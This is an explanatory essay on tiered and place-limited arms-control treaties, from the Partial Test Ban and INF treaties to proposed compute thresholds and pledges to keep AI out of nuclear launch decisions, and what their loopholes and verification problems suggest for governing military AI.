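# Tiered and domain-limited restrictions on AI systems

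## What a tiered restriction is and how one can fail

A tiered restriction sorts weapons or other systems into classes and treats each class differently, from prohibition to free use. A domain-limited restriction forbids a system in some places or for some functions and leaves it legal otherwise. States have written partial rules for weapons since the nineteenth century, and many rules that governments and researchers now propose for artificial intelligence (AI) follow the same pattern.

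Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectile. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the rule technically allowed this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty in force today, bans its members from using chemical weapons in war at all, however they are delivered.

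### What every scheme needs

The canister loophole came from a badly placed dividing line, but a tiered scheme needs other parts too, as an example can show. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) suggests that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Suppose the weight limit is 25 kilograms, a figure chosen only for illustration.

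The dividing line separates what states fear from what they will tolerate, in this case small armed drones from large ones. The measure, here weight in kilograms, determines which side of the line a machine falls on. The threshold is the value at which a machine passes from one tier to the next, here 25 kilograms. Weight is also a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the danger itself. People fear a swarm mostly because of its software, but nobody can tell what software an aircraft runs by looking at the outside, while anyone can weigh it. Several Cold War treaties also used proxies. They limited or banned whole classes of missile, although the real worry was nuclear warheads, because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check.

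Each side of the line needs its own rule. Below 25 kilograms the rule is prohibition, while above it states might allow everything or ask for registration and reports. States also need a way to check compliance, though not necessarily through inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because states could see each other's large warships being built in shipyards.

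The remaining part, a way to revise, probably matters more for AI than it did for battleships. One common proxy for what an AI model can do is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. But the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition database, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that pace, a threshold left unchanged for three years would be sixteen times too high for the capability its drafters had in mind.

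Drafters can avoid some of this problem by defining the restriction by purpose. The international protocol on blinding lasers forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power, so a stronger laser doesn't make the text obsolete. But purpose is harder to measure than wattage, and a state has some freedom in how it describes the purpose of its own equipment.

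### Capability, domain and weapon class

Proposals to restrict AI draw lines in three main ways. One is a capability line, which depends on what a system can do or on a proxy for it. Lamberth and Scharre, for example, suggest that governments may need export controls on trained models above a certain compute threshold, in addition to the controls on chips. Developers could still export models below the threshold to any country.

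A restriction by deployment domain depends on what the AI system is used for. A rule might bar AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons without restricting the use of the same software to schedule truck maintenance at the same base. The rule applies to weak and strong models alike.

The weapon-class line needs two more definitions. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN texts call it a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a UN expert group's working draft, counts a weapon as one even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. All weapons, autonomous or not, already fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate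 harm to civilians, and take precautions when they attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with that law, recommends two levels of restriction on autonomous weapons. Its working paper of August 2026 proposes a ban on those designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). The rest could attack only military objectives "by nature", which roughly means things like tanks and warships that are military in themselves. It is not yet clear whether either proposal will become law. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which the talks are held, agreed to spend two years working on an instrument but did not settle its legal force, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

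### Five ways to leak

A tiered scheme can fail because somebody breaks it, but the more common worry is that something it permits turns out to be dangerous. This can happen in five ways.

*Displacement* occurs when effort moves from the restricted tier or domain into the permitted one. For example, engineers barred from working on 20-kilogram armed drones work on 40-kilogram ones instead.

*Building to the limit* means designing a system to sit just on the legal side of a threshold, usually just under it, while keeping as much capability as possible. Under the drone rule, a manufacturer doing this would build a very capable aircraft that weighs 25.1 kilograms.

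*Relabelling* means describing a system differently, without changing what it does, so that it falls into a permitted class. For example, the manufacturer leaves the 20-kilogram drone unchanged but now sells it for crop surveys.

*Conversion* turns a permitted system into a forbidden one, often quickly, by refitting it or loading new software. For example, a drone that was actually used to survey crops can be carrying a grenade a week later.

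An *exemption* is a user, purpose or design that the rule's own text excludes. The drone rule might exempt police forces.

Better inspection doesn't help with displacement, building to the limit or exemptions, because everyone involved is obeying the rule. Only a better or revised line helps. Relabelling is a dispute about facts and words, so inspectors can help if they have access. Conversion is mainly a problem of time. Inspectors have some chance of noticing if a forbidden drone differs from a legal one by a bolted-on part. If the difference is in software, Scharre and Lamberth note that a state can install the update across a whole fleet after the inspectors leave.

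### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known reason to distrust partial limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) considers two sides that would both rather agree on a limit than have none. At almost any limit they might choose, at least one side would have conceded more if pressed, and the other often knows it. Each side must therefore work out where the other expects it to stop, while the other is doing the same. Reasoning about the merits doesn't end this regress, but a focal point does, meaning a point that stands out to both sides because it is simple or unique, or because there is a precedent for it.

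A difference of degree doesn't stand out in that way. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly stop there, but if he goes to 49 the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river, and both armies know it, but a field a mile behind the river is no better a place to stop than the next field.

Schelling applied this to the Second World War, in which the main belligerents did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by defenders, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. "No gas" raised no such questions, and two enemies who could barely communicate could both arrive at it. He later made the same case about nuclear weapons, in passages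 of his *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. If ten bombs are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not, and the same problem arises in allowing strikes on enemy airfields but not on bridges.

Schelling's argument is often read as one against partial limits in general, but it allows those that mark a difference in kind, as many do. The Korean War, his main example of a restrained war, depended on such limits. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu river into China, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. Both sides kept to these limits while fighting without much restraint inside them. Rivers and coastlines worked as limits, and so did the distinction between nuclear and all other weapons, even though the largest conventional raids could match a small nuclear bomb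 in explosive power.

AI proposals differ widely by that standard. "No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons" is somewhat like the river, provided that states can agree on what counts as AI and what counts as the decision. A compute threshold is a point on a smooth scale, and nothing about any particular number of FLOP explains why the line is there rather than at twice that number. The ImageNet figures suggest that a scheme for AI has to be able to move its threshold, but each move weakens the expectation that the new line will hold.

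Schelling was mostly writing about tacit bargains, however, in which each side shows by its conduct what limit it proposes. He says that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Legislators and treaty drafters have both, so they can write an arbitrary number into a restriction. It is unclear whether that number would survive once someone important wanted it moved. Schelling's claim that focal points also influence explicit negotiations, though less strongly, gives some reason for concern.

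History seems to support him. Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present and concluded that simple bans on a whole weapon have generally lasted better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. They count the bans on chemical and biological weapons, exploding bullets, blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions as largely successful. Rules limiting how states could use submarines and bombers collapsed in wartime, when states began attacking the forbidden targets too.

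One reason not to rely too heavily on this is that the bans on Scharre and Lamberth's list are less total than they sound. The blinding-laser ban permits "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person temporarily. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot-control agents in battle but lets police use them on a crowd, which makes it a domain-limited rule in that respect. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions open with a promise never to use the weapon under any circumstances, and put their complicated exceptions in the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth point this out, and think the drafters did it on purpose because a rule that looks absolute does more to stigmatise a weapon.

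The other reason is that the partial rules covered submarines and bombers, which were harder to restrict because they were far more useful than blinding lasers ever were. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that limits on submarines and aircraft might have held if air defences had kept pace with bombers, or if merchant ships had been easier for submarines to attack while following the rules. They also suggest that total bans might have worked. We can't tell from these cases which approach would have succeeded, since nobody tried a total ban on a weapon that valuable and kept it through a world war.

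### Why states settle for part

Comparing tiered restrictions with a total ban has limited practical use for AI, because a total ban on military AI is not available. Lamberth and Scharre call it unworkable. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and a promise of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". It would have been unclear whether such a promise covered a civilian railway that carried troops or a factory that could switch to making shells. Much of what armies want from AI also has civilian uses, such as predicting when an engine will need repair or sorting images. "No gas" worked because people could agree on what it forbade, and they can't do that for "no AI".

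States in the industrial age had more success when they restricted particular uses of a technology. They restricted exploding bullets, for example, and never tried to ban chemistry. Some of their rules still failed, such as those on submarines, but not because submarines were hard to define.

The other argument for partial limits is that states are more willing to accept a tiered restriction, because it lets them keep the capabilities with the most military value. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to military value. The laser ban succeeded partly because it was narrow. It prohibits permanent blinding but still lets armies incapacitate soldiers with dazzlers. A small agreement may also lead to a larger one. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions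 possible.

If an AI treaty restricts only systems that no army wanted, states will comply perfectly and nothing will change. States do sometimes give up things of some value. Most stopped using poison gas even though it was useful, at least for forcing enemy troops to fight in masks, in which they see, breathe and shoot badly. But there is little sign that states give up things of decisive value, and many armed forces think AI has that kind of value.

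### Which factors tiers help and which they hurt

Scharre and Lamberth sort the causes of successful arms control into two groups. *Desirability* depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes needless suffering, indiscriminate harm and threats to stability or the political order. *Feasibility* depends on whether states are clear about what to refrain from, whether they can comply and verify that others comply, and how many of them must cooperate. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high. The scheme builds on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor.

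Tiers clearly make an agreement more desirable. Militaries give up less, and drafters can focus on what people find most repellent, as the ICRC does in singling out machines that target human beings. But tiers also remove some of the stigma, because it is harder to make people feel that a weapon is unacceptable when the same army openly displays a permitted version of it.

Tiers mostly make a restriction less feasible. They make it less clear unless the line is drawn at a natural break. But Crootof finds that narrow bans do well if they clearly define what is and isn't allowed, so narrowness alone does no harm.

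A tiered restriction is harder to comply with than a complete ban, because a state that keeps a weapon for permitted uses can break the rule by accident. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A country without bombers cannot make that mistake. Similarly, an autonomous weapon permitted to attack vehicles but not people could attack a person if it misclassified an image.

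Verification is also harder when the permitted and forbidden versions look alike, as "smart" and "dumb" bombs do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that checks in nuclear arms control rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that nothing comparable yet exists for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems in advance. A physical proxy avoids this problem but can forbid or permit the wrong systems. The drone rule is easy to check because it ignores AI altogether, so it also forbids small armed drones without AI and permits large ones that rely heavily on it.

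Tiers can improve one of the feasibility factors by reducing the number of states that have to agree. Few countries could build long-range missiles during the Cold War, so few had to sign agreements limiting them. A high compute threshold may have the same effect, since training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money. It is unclear how long this effect would last. Lamberth and Scharre reported in 2023 that open-source equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, two of OpenAI's early generative models, had appeared after 14 and 15 months. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it.

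The Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the main historical exception to the rule about simplicity. The treaties had intricate limits, and many of them worked for years. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to two factors. Only two countries were involved, and the treaties governed what each side built and deployed in peacetime. These factors bear on which AI tiers have better odds. Compute limits on training also apply in peacetime, and they might involve relatively few parties while few actors can afford the largest training runs. Rules about what an autonomous weapon may attack have neither advantage, because many countries can build such weapons and the rules have to hold during a war.

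## Treaties that ban a weapon in some places and allow it in others

Several Cold War treaties banned a weapon or a test in the atmosphere, in orbit, on the seabed or on land, but left it legal elsewhere. Location makes a good boundary by Schelling's standard, because a test is either underground or not, and nobody has to defend a numerical limit. But a state that wants to keep the weapon can easily move it to a place the treaty allows, and whether that defeats the treaty depends on the treaty's purpose.

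### Nuclear tests move underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the *Partial Test Ban Treaty* in Moscow in August 1963. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that sets them off.

Officially, all three governments wanted to end every kind of test, but they couldn't agree on inspections. Other states can detect an explosion in the air from far away, whereas in 1963 a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. American negotiators therefore asked to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet negotiators would accept only a few visits a year. The three governments then left underground tests out of the ban.

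The drafters did prevent one kind of relabelling by banning "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. A state therefore cannot set off a bomb in the open and call it canal digging. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes Acting Secretary of State George Ball's explanation to President Kennedy that peaceful explosions are too hard to tell from weapon tests without additional controls.

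The counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They leave out the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. "Open" means in the atmosphere or, in a few cases, under water.

| Country | Open, 1945–1963 | Underground, 1945–1963 | Open, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
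| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three original parties stopped testing in the open, but they tested more often than before, averaging about 41 explosions a year from 1964 to 1992, compared with 31 a year up to 1963. Testing moved underground on a very large scale, although this shift had started before the treaty. The United States carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, so it already knew how to test underground when it signed. France and China never joined, and they kept testing in the open until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

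Fallout nevertheless fell steeply. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation roughly estimates that the average person's dose from fallout peaked at 0.14 millisieverts a year in 1963 and had dropped almost tenfold by 1979. (Natural sources give people a little over 2 millisieverts a year.) Radioactive carbon in the air nearly doubled between 1955 and 1963 and has declined ever since, according to *Radiocarbon Tracers in Toxicology and Medicine*.

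The treaty doesn't account for the whole decline, because some of the debris decays within weeks and the oceans absorb carbon regardless. But it did keep most new radioactive material out of the atmosphere, because a small number of huge explosions had caused most of the contamination. The UN committee attributes over 90 per cent of the fission yield of all atmospheric tests, the part that produces most of the fallout, to bombs above one megaton.

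Some radioactivity still escaped from underground tests. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* reports that many of these tests vented radioactive material into the air, while the UN committee describes such releases as infrequent. Both descriptions could be fair, since even a small share of the roughly 1,500 underground tests could be many tests.

The treaty's preamble also set the goal of ending all nuclear tests "for all time", as a step towards ending the arms race, but the treaty did not achieve this. Underground tests keep fallout out of people's bodies, but designers still learn whether the warhead works. The Arms Control Association notes that the overwhelming majority of tests served to develop weapons or study their effects. The treaty may even have delayed a full ban, since fallout had been the public's main worry. A comprehensive test ban did not open for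 signature until 1996. It is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires are missing, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Before they signed the partial ban, all three powers had followed a simpler rule, refraining from all testing from November 1958 to September 1961. The Soviet Union then resumed with 59 tests in the last months of 1961, and 1962 became the busiest year of testing ever. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple rules, because the halt rested on separate promises that each government could drop at will. Still, it suggests that the partial ban lasted partly because it let the weapons laboratories continue some of their work.

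### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The treaty is stricter about the Moon, where it also bans all military bases, manoeuvres and weapon tests. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or long-range nuclear missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets. Neither superpower would have signed a treaty that banned those missiles.

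The Soviet Union soon had a weapon that sat almost exactly on this line. Its fractional orbital bombardment system used a large rocket to put a warhead into low orbit, then fired a braking engine to bring it down before it completed one orbit. A normal missile flies from the Soviet Union to America over the Arctic, which American radars covered, but a warhead in orbit could take the longer route over the South Pole.

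Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, disclosed the system in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He said it did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests had not carried nuclear weapons. The treaty does not define "orbit", and some lawyers have found his reading generous, since an object travelling at orbital speed and height is arguably in orbit even if someone plans to stop it.

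The Soviet Union kept 18 launchers for the system from 1969 until 1983. The damage was limited because the weapon was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead, and because American satellites that could detect launches soon removed much of the surprise. The SALT II agreement of 1979 banned fractional orbital missiles by name. It never entered into force, but the Soviet Union retired the system anyway. According to the Pentagon, China sent a glide vehicle on a fractional orbit in 2021. China said it was a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

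The more recent American allegation dates from February 2024, when the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. US officials later described it as a nuclear device carried on a satellite. Exploding it could disable satellites across a wide region, largely regardless of who owned them. An American high-altitude test in 1962 accidentally damaged several satellites. Placing such a weapon in orbit would plainly violate the Outer Space Treaty, and setting it off would also violate the test ban.

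American officials have linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit with unusually high radiation, but they do not claim that it carries a nuclear weapon. Russia says that it is testing how electronics cope with radiation, and President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia opposes nuclear weapons in space. The United States has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't really settle the matter. The treaty allows parties to visit each other's installations on the Moon, but it gives nobody the right to look inside a satellite.

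Governments have also argued about where to draw the line. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, complaining that it did not adequately address other weapons in space. That December the General Assembly passed a resolution affirming the same duty. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* gives the vote as 167 to 4, with Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea against and China among six abstentions. Russia's complaint may well have been tactical, but a state can always object to what a partial ban leaves out.

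States have deployed fairly few of the weapons that remain permitted. No treaty stops them from building conventional anti-satellite weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth note that both superpowers demonstrated such weapons and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s. Several countries have since destroyed satellites in tests, but none has deployed these weapons widely. One restraint is that debris from a destroyed satellite can stay in orbit for years and threaten every state's satellites, including those of the state that fired. In 2022 the United States unilaterally pledged to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

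### Antarctica and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty (1959) reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapon tests and nuclear explosions, though armed forces may carry supplies and staff for scientists. Observers from the consultative parties, which have a say in running the treaty, may inspect any station at any time. The narrower Seabed Treaty (1971) bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, but allows other weapons there.

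Both treaties have held. The obvious explanation, that nobody wanted the weapons they banned, is nearly right for the seabed. The superpowers gave up the option of fixing launchers to the ocean floor but kept missile submarines, which do the same job and are much harder to find because they can move.

The treaty did not cover the part of the seabed that had military value. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, the Soviet Union proposed to demilitarise the ocean floor entirely and open every installation to inspection. The United States refused because it relied on seabed sensors to listen for submarines and did not want Soviet inspectors near them. It argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large and elaborate to hide. The parties agreed to monitor each other by their own means.

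Antarctica is a less clear case. Argentina, Britain and Chile claimed overlapping parts of it, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Some states therefore did want a military presence there, though none wanted it very much. The treaty set the claims aside without ruling on them, which removed most of the reason for sending troops.

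Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on taking war into new domains have succeeded only where the line was clear and crossing it had little military value. These treaties were still useful because they spared each side from having to prepare for the other to cross the line. If the United States had suspected that the Soviet Union was planning missile silos on the seabed, it might have built some too, even if it had little interest in them.

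### Missiles banned on land and allowed at sea

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The treaty still allowed missiles with the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned intermediate-range missiles launched from land but allowed those launched from sea or air. The treaty singled out land-based missiles because Soviet SS-20s and American Pershing IIs on land in Europe could reach their targets within minutes, and each side feared that the other might use them to strike first. The ban applied worldwide. An earlier plan would have let the Soviet Union keep some SS-20s in Asia, but the negotiators dropped it, partly because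 those missiles were mobile and could have been moved back to Europe. By the deadline in June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Both sides kept long-range cruise missiles at sea, and the United States later used many of them in its wars. This shift to the sea did little harm to the treaty, which was not meant to reduce the total number of cruise missiles. The treaty's problems came from a smaller allowance in its text.

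Navies often test a new missile from land before they put it on a ship. The treaty therefore let each side fire a sea-based cruise missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land, if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, set out the US claim that Russia had used this allowance to develop a banned missile, the 9M729.

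Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which looked like a legal test of a missile meant for ships. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which looked like a legal test of a short-range army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly to a forbidden range from a mobile launcher. Coats said that Russia had completed the tests by 2015 and had fielded several battalions of the missile by the end of 2018. He said it had probably counted on permitted cruise missiles under development at the same site to help conceal the 9M729.

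If this account is right, it was a case of relabelling. The long flight was legal only if the missile really was meant for ships, and the short flight was legal only if the missile couldn't go further. An observer could see the violation only by knowing that both tests used the same missile.

Russia denied all of this. In January 2019 its defence ministry showed foreign officers and journalists in Moscow what it said was the 9M729's canister and launcher. The ministry said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres, slightly less than that of an older missile, and was larger because it carried a heavier warhead. American diplomats stayed away, arguing that looking at a canister can't show how far a missile flies. Their objection was reasonable, but the United States never published the flight data behind its own claim, so outsiders had to choose between two governments' assertions.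 Later evidence favours the American claim, although it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

Russia also objected to the American missile-defence site in Romania, which uses a land version of the Mk 41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Washington answered that the site lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch Tomahawks. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land in California. The test doesn't prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty, but it shows how hard it is to reassure a rival when the difference between a legal launcher and an illegal one lies partly in software.

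Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts the INF Treaty's verification system among the strongest in nuclear arms control. He finds that these systems have had no known major failures and that they caught the few known attempts at serious violation, such as the development of a banned missile. But the INF Treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States must have found that missile, Russia's 9M729, through its own intelligence. Finding it didn't save the treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and withdrew five years later, with the missile in service. By then, both governments had grown uneasy about China, which had never signed the treaty and was free to build the same missiles.

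### Tanks west of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks there, but the Soviet Union could keep as many as it liked east of the Urals. The purpose was to make a surprise attack in Europe impossible, and tanks in Siberia would have to be moved west by rail before they could take part in one.

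The Soviet Union took advantage of this during the talks by moving more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals, where it would not have to destroy them. No rule forbade this, since the treaty did not yet exist. Western governments were annoyed, but the move gave them part of what they wanted by putting the equipment thousands of kilometres from the front. Much of it rusted in the open. Some of it may have mattered later, as Russia drew heavily on old depots in Siberia and the Far East to replace the tanks it lost in Ukraine after 2022.

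In a second manoeuvre, the Soviet Union kept the equipment in Europe but transferred three motor-rifle divisions from the army to the navy. Soviet officials then argued that the divisions' tanks didn't count towards the treaty's limits, because the two alliances had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks. NATO replied that a tank on land counts whoever owns it, and the US government withheld the treaty from the Senate until the dispute was settled.

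In June 1991 the Soviet Union gave way on most of this. It agreed to offset the naval units' equipment with cuts elsewhere, and promised to destroy or convert another 14,500 pieces east of the Urals. NATO corrected both the displacement and the relabelling, but it had unusual advantages. It could count the tanks, it knew which divisions they had come from, and it had not yet ratified a treaty that Moscow badly wanted.

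The parties destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment in the treaty area within a few years. The treaty was only partly responsible for ending the danger of a surprise attack, since the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and stopped taking part altogether in 2015. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe were the likely reason for the suspension. When Russia gathered its forces around Ukraine in 2021, it had not sent the other parties the treaty's yearly data for over a decade.

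### When a line drawn by place holds

These limits lasted longest where the permitted place served a state almost as well as the forbidden one. States could still test nuclear bombs underground, and submarines served them better than silos on the seabed. Russia seems to have turned against the INF Treaty's limit once it decided that missiles at sea were no longer a good enough substitute for missiles on trucks. Limits on software can meet this condition as easily as limits on any weapon. Armed forces give up very little under a rule that bars AI from one function and allows it in many others, provided that older methods can still do that one job well.

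Restrictions by place also worked better when the harm depended on location. Fallout comes from explosions in the open, so moving tests underground removed that harm, but the knowledge gained from a test doesn't depend on where it happens. A geographical restriction on AI looks weak because people can use a model from almost anywhere, whichever country it runs in. A restriction by function, such as one on AI's role in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, can work better because the danger there comes from what the software controls.

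Other states also have to be able to detect violations. An explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, and satellites can photograph a column of tanks or a missile on a truck. They can't photograph a missile's range, which caused problems for the INF Treaty. Violations involving software are mostly hard to see too. Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably couldn't tell whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in its nuclear command systems. They are more hopeful about rules for outward behaviour, such as how an uncrewed warship acts near other vessels, because the other crews can watch it.

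Crossing the line should also be slow, so that other states have time to respond. Bringing thousands of tanks back from Siberia takes weeks and many trains, which other states can see. The 9M729 missile took years to develop, and the United States noticed before Russia had fielded it. An AI system could cross the line through a software update, which gives other states no such warning.

Unlike software, the chips that run it have a location. Baker considers treaties on training large AI models in data centres and finds that states have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He thinks checks on chips could become about as manageable as those were if engineers first develop ways to inspect the hardware without exposing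 the owner's secrets. An inspector who knows where the chips are still cannot tell what they are computing, so Baker's proposal depends on mechanisms built into the chips. It covers only industrial-scale training and would not apply to a finished model small enough to run on a drone.

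## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The narrowest domain limit that states have accepted for AI covers only one function, the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have each said that humans will keep control of that decision. Their statements are not treaties, and they differ in how much of the work leading up to the decision they cover.

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the three Western powers jointly pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, also quotes their national versions. The American version keeps a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain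 promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI its strategic systems contain.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China accepted part of it on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account of the meeting adds the words "instead of AI". Russia has joined neither statement.

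American law adds little. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but the clause carries no penalty. A 2023 bill would have gone further and barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

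### From the first warning to the launch

In a nuclear crisis, satellites and radars scan for missiles in flight, and officers assess whether a warning is real. Advisers then present options to the leader, who chooses one and authorises it. The order goes to crews in silos, submarines or aircraft, along with codes that prove where it came from. The crews check the codes and launch. No known system lets a leader launch the missiles directly, partly because requiring other people to carry out the order helps prevent unauthorised launches.

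The two joint statements cover different parts of this chain:

| Step | US, Britain and France, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and early warning | Arguably covered, as "informing" | Silent |
| Assessment of the warning | Arguably covered, as "informing" | Silent |
| Options for the leader | Covered, if "critical" | Silent |
| Decision and authorisation | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission of the order | Covered, as "executing" | Silent |
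| Launch by the crew | Covered, as "executing" | Unclear |
| Flight to the target | Unclear | Silent |

Much depends on which actions count as "critical", and each government decides that for itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that it is also unclear whether "the loop" includes judging early-warning data or recommending targets. The article describes a hypothetical chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data and gives the leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. A human is technically in the loop because the leader still decides, but he has nothing else to base the decision on. People also tend to defer to computers (automation bias).

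Such a chain would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 pledge, which mentions "informing" a decision, but it would comply with the Biden–Xi statement. A government could also keep a system outside that statement by relabeling it "decision support", however much weight its recommendations carried. The same problem arises in conventional warfare when an officer approves targets that software has chosen.

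### The General Assembly asks for more

In 2025 Mexico and five other states proposed a UN resolution that would close much of this gap. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Those systems usually include early warning, planning and the transmission of orders. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies promising that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

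The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for the Singapore research school RSIS in January 2026, note that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

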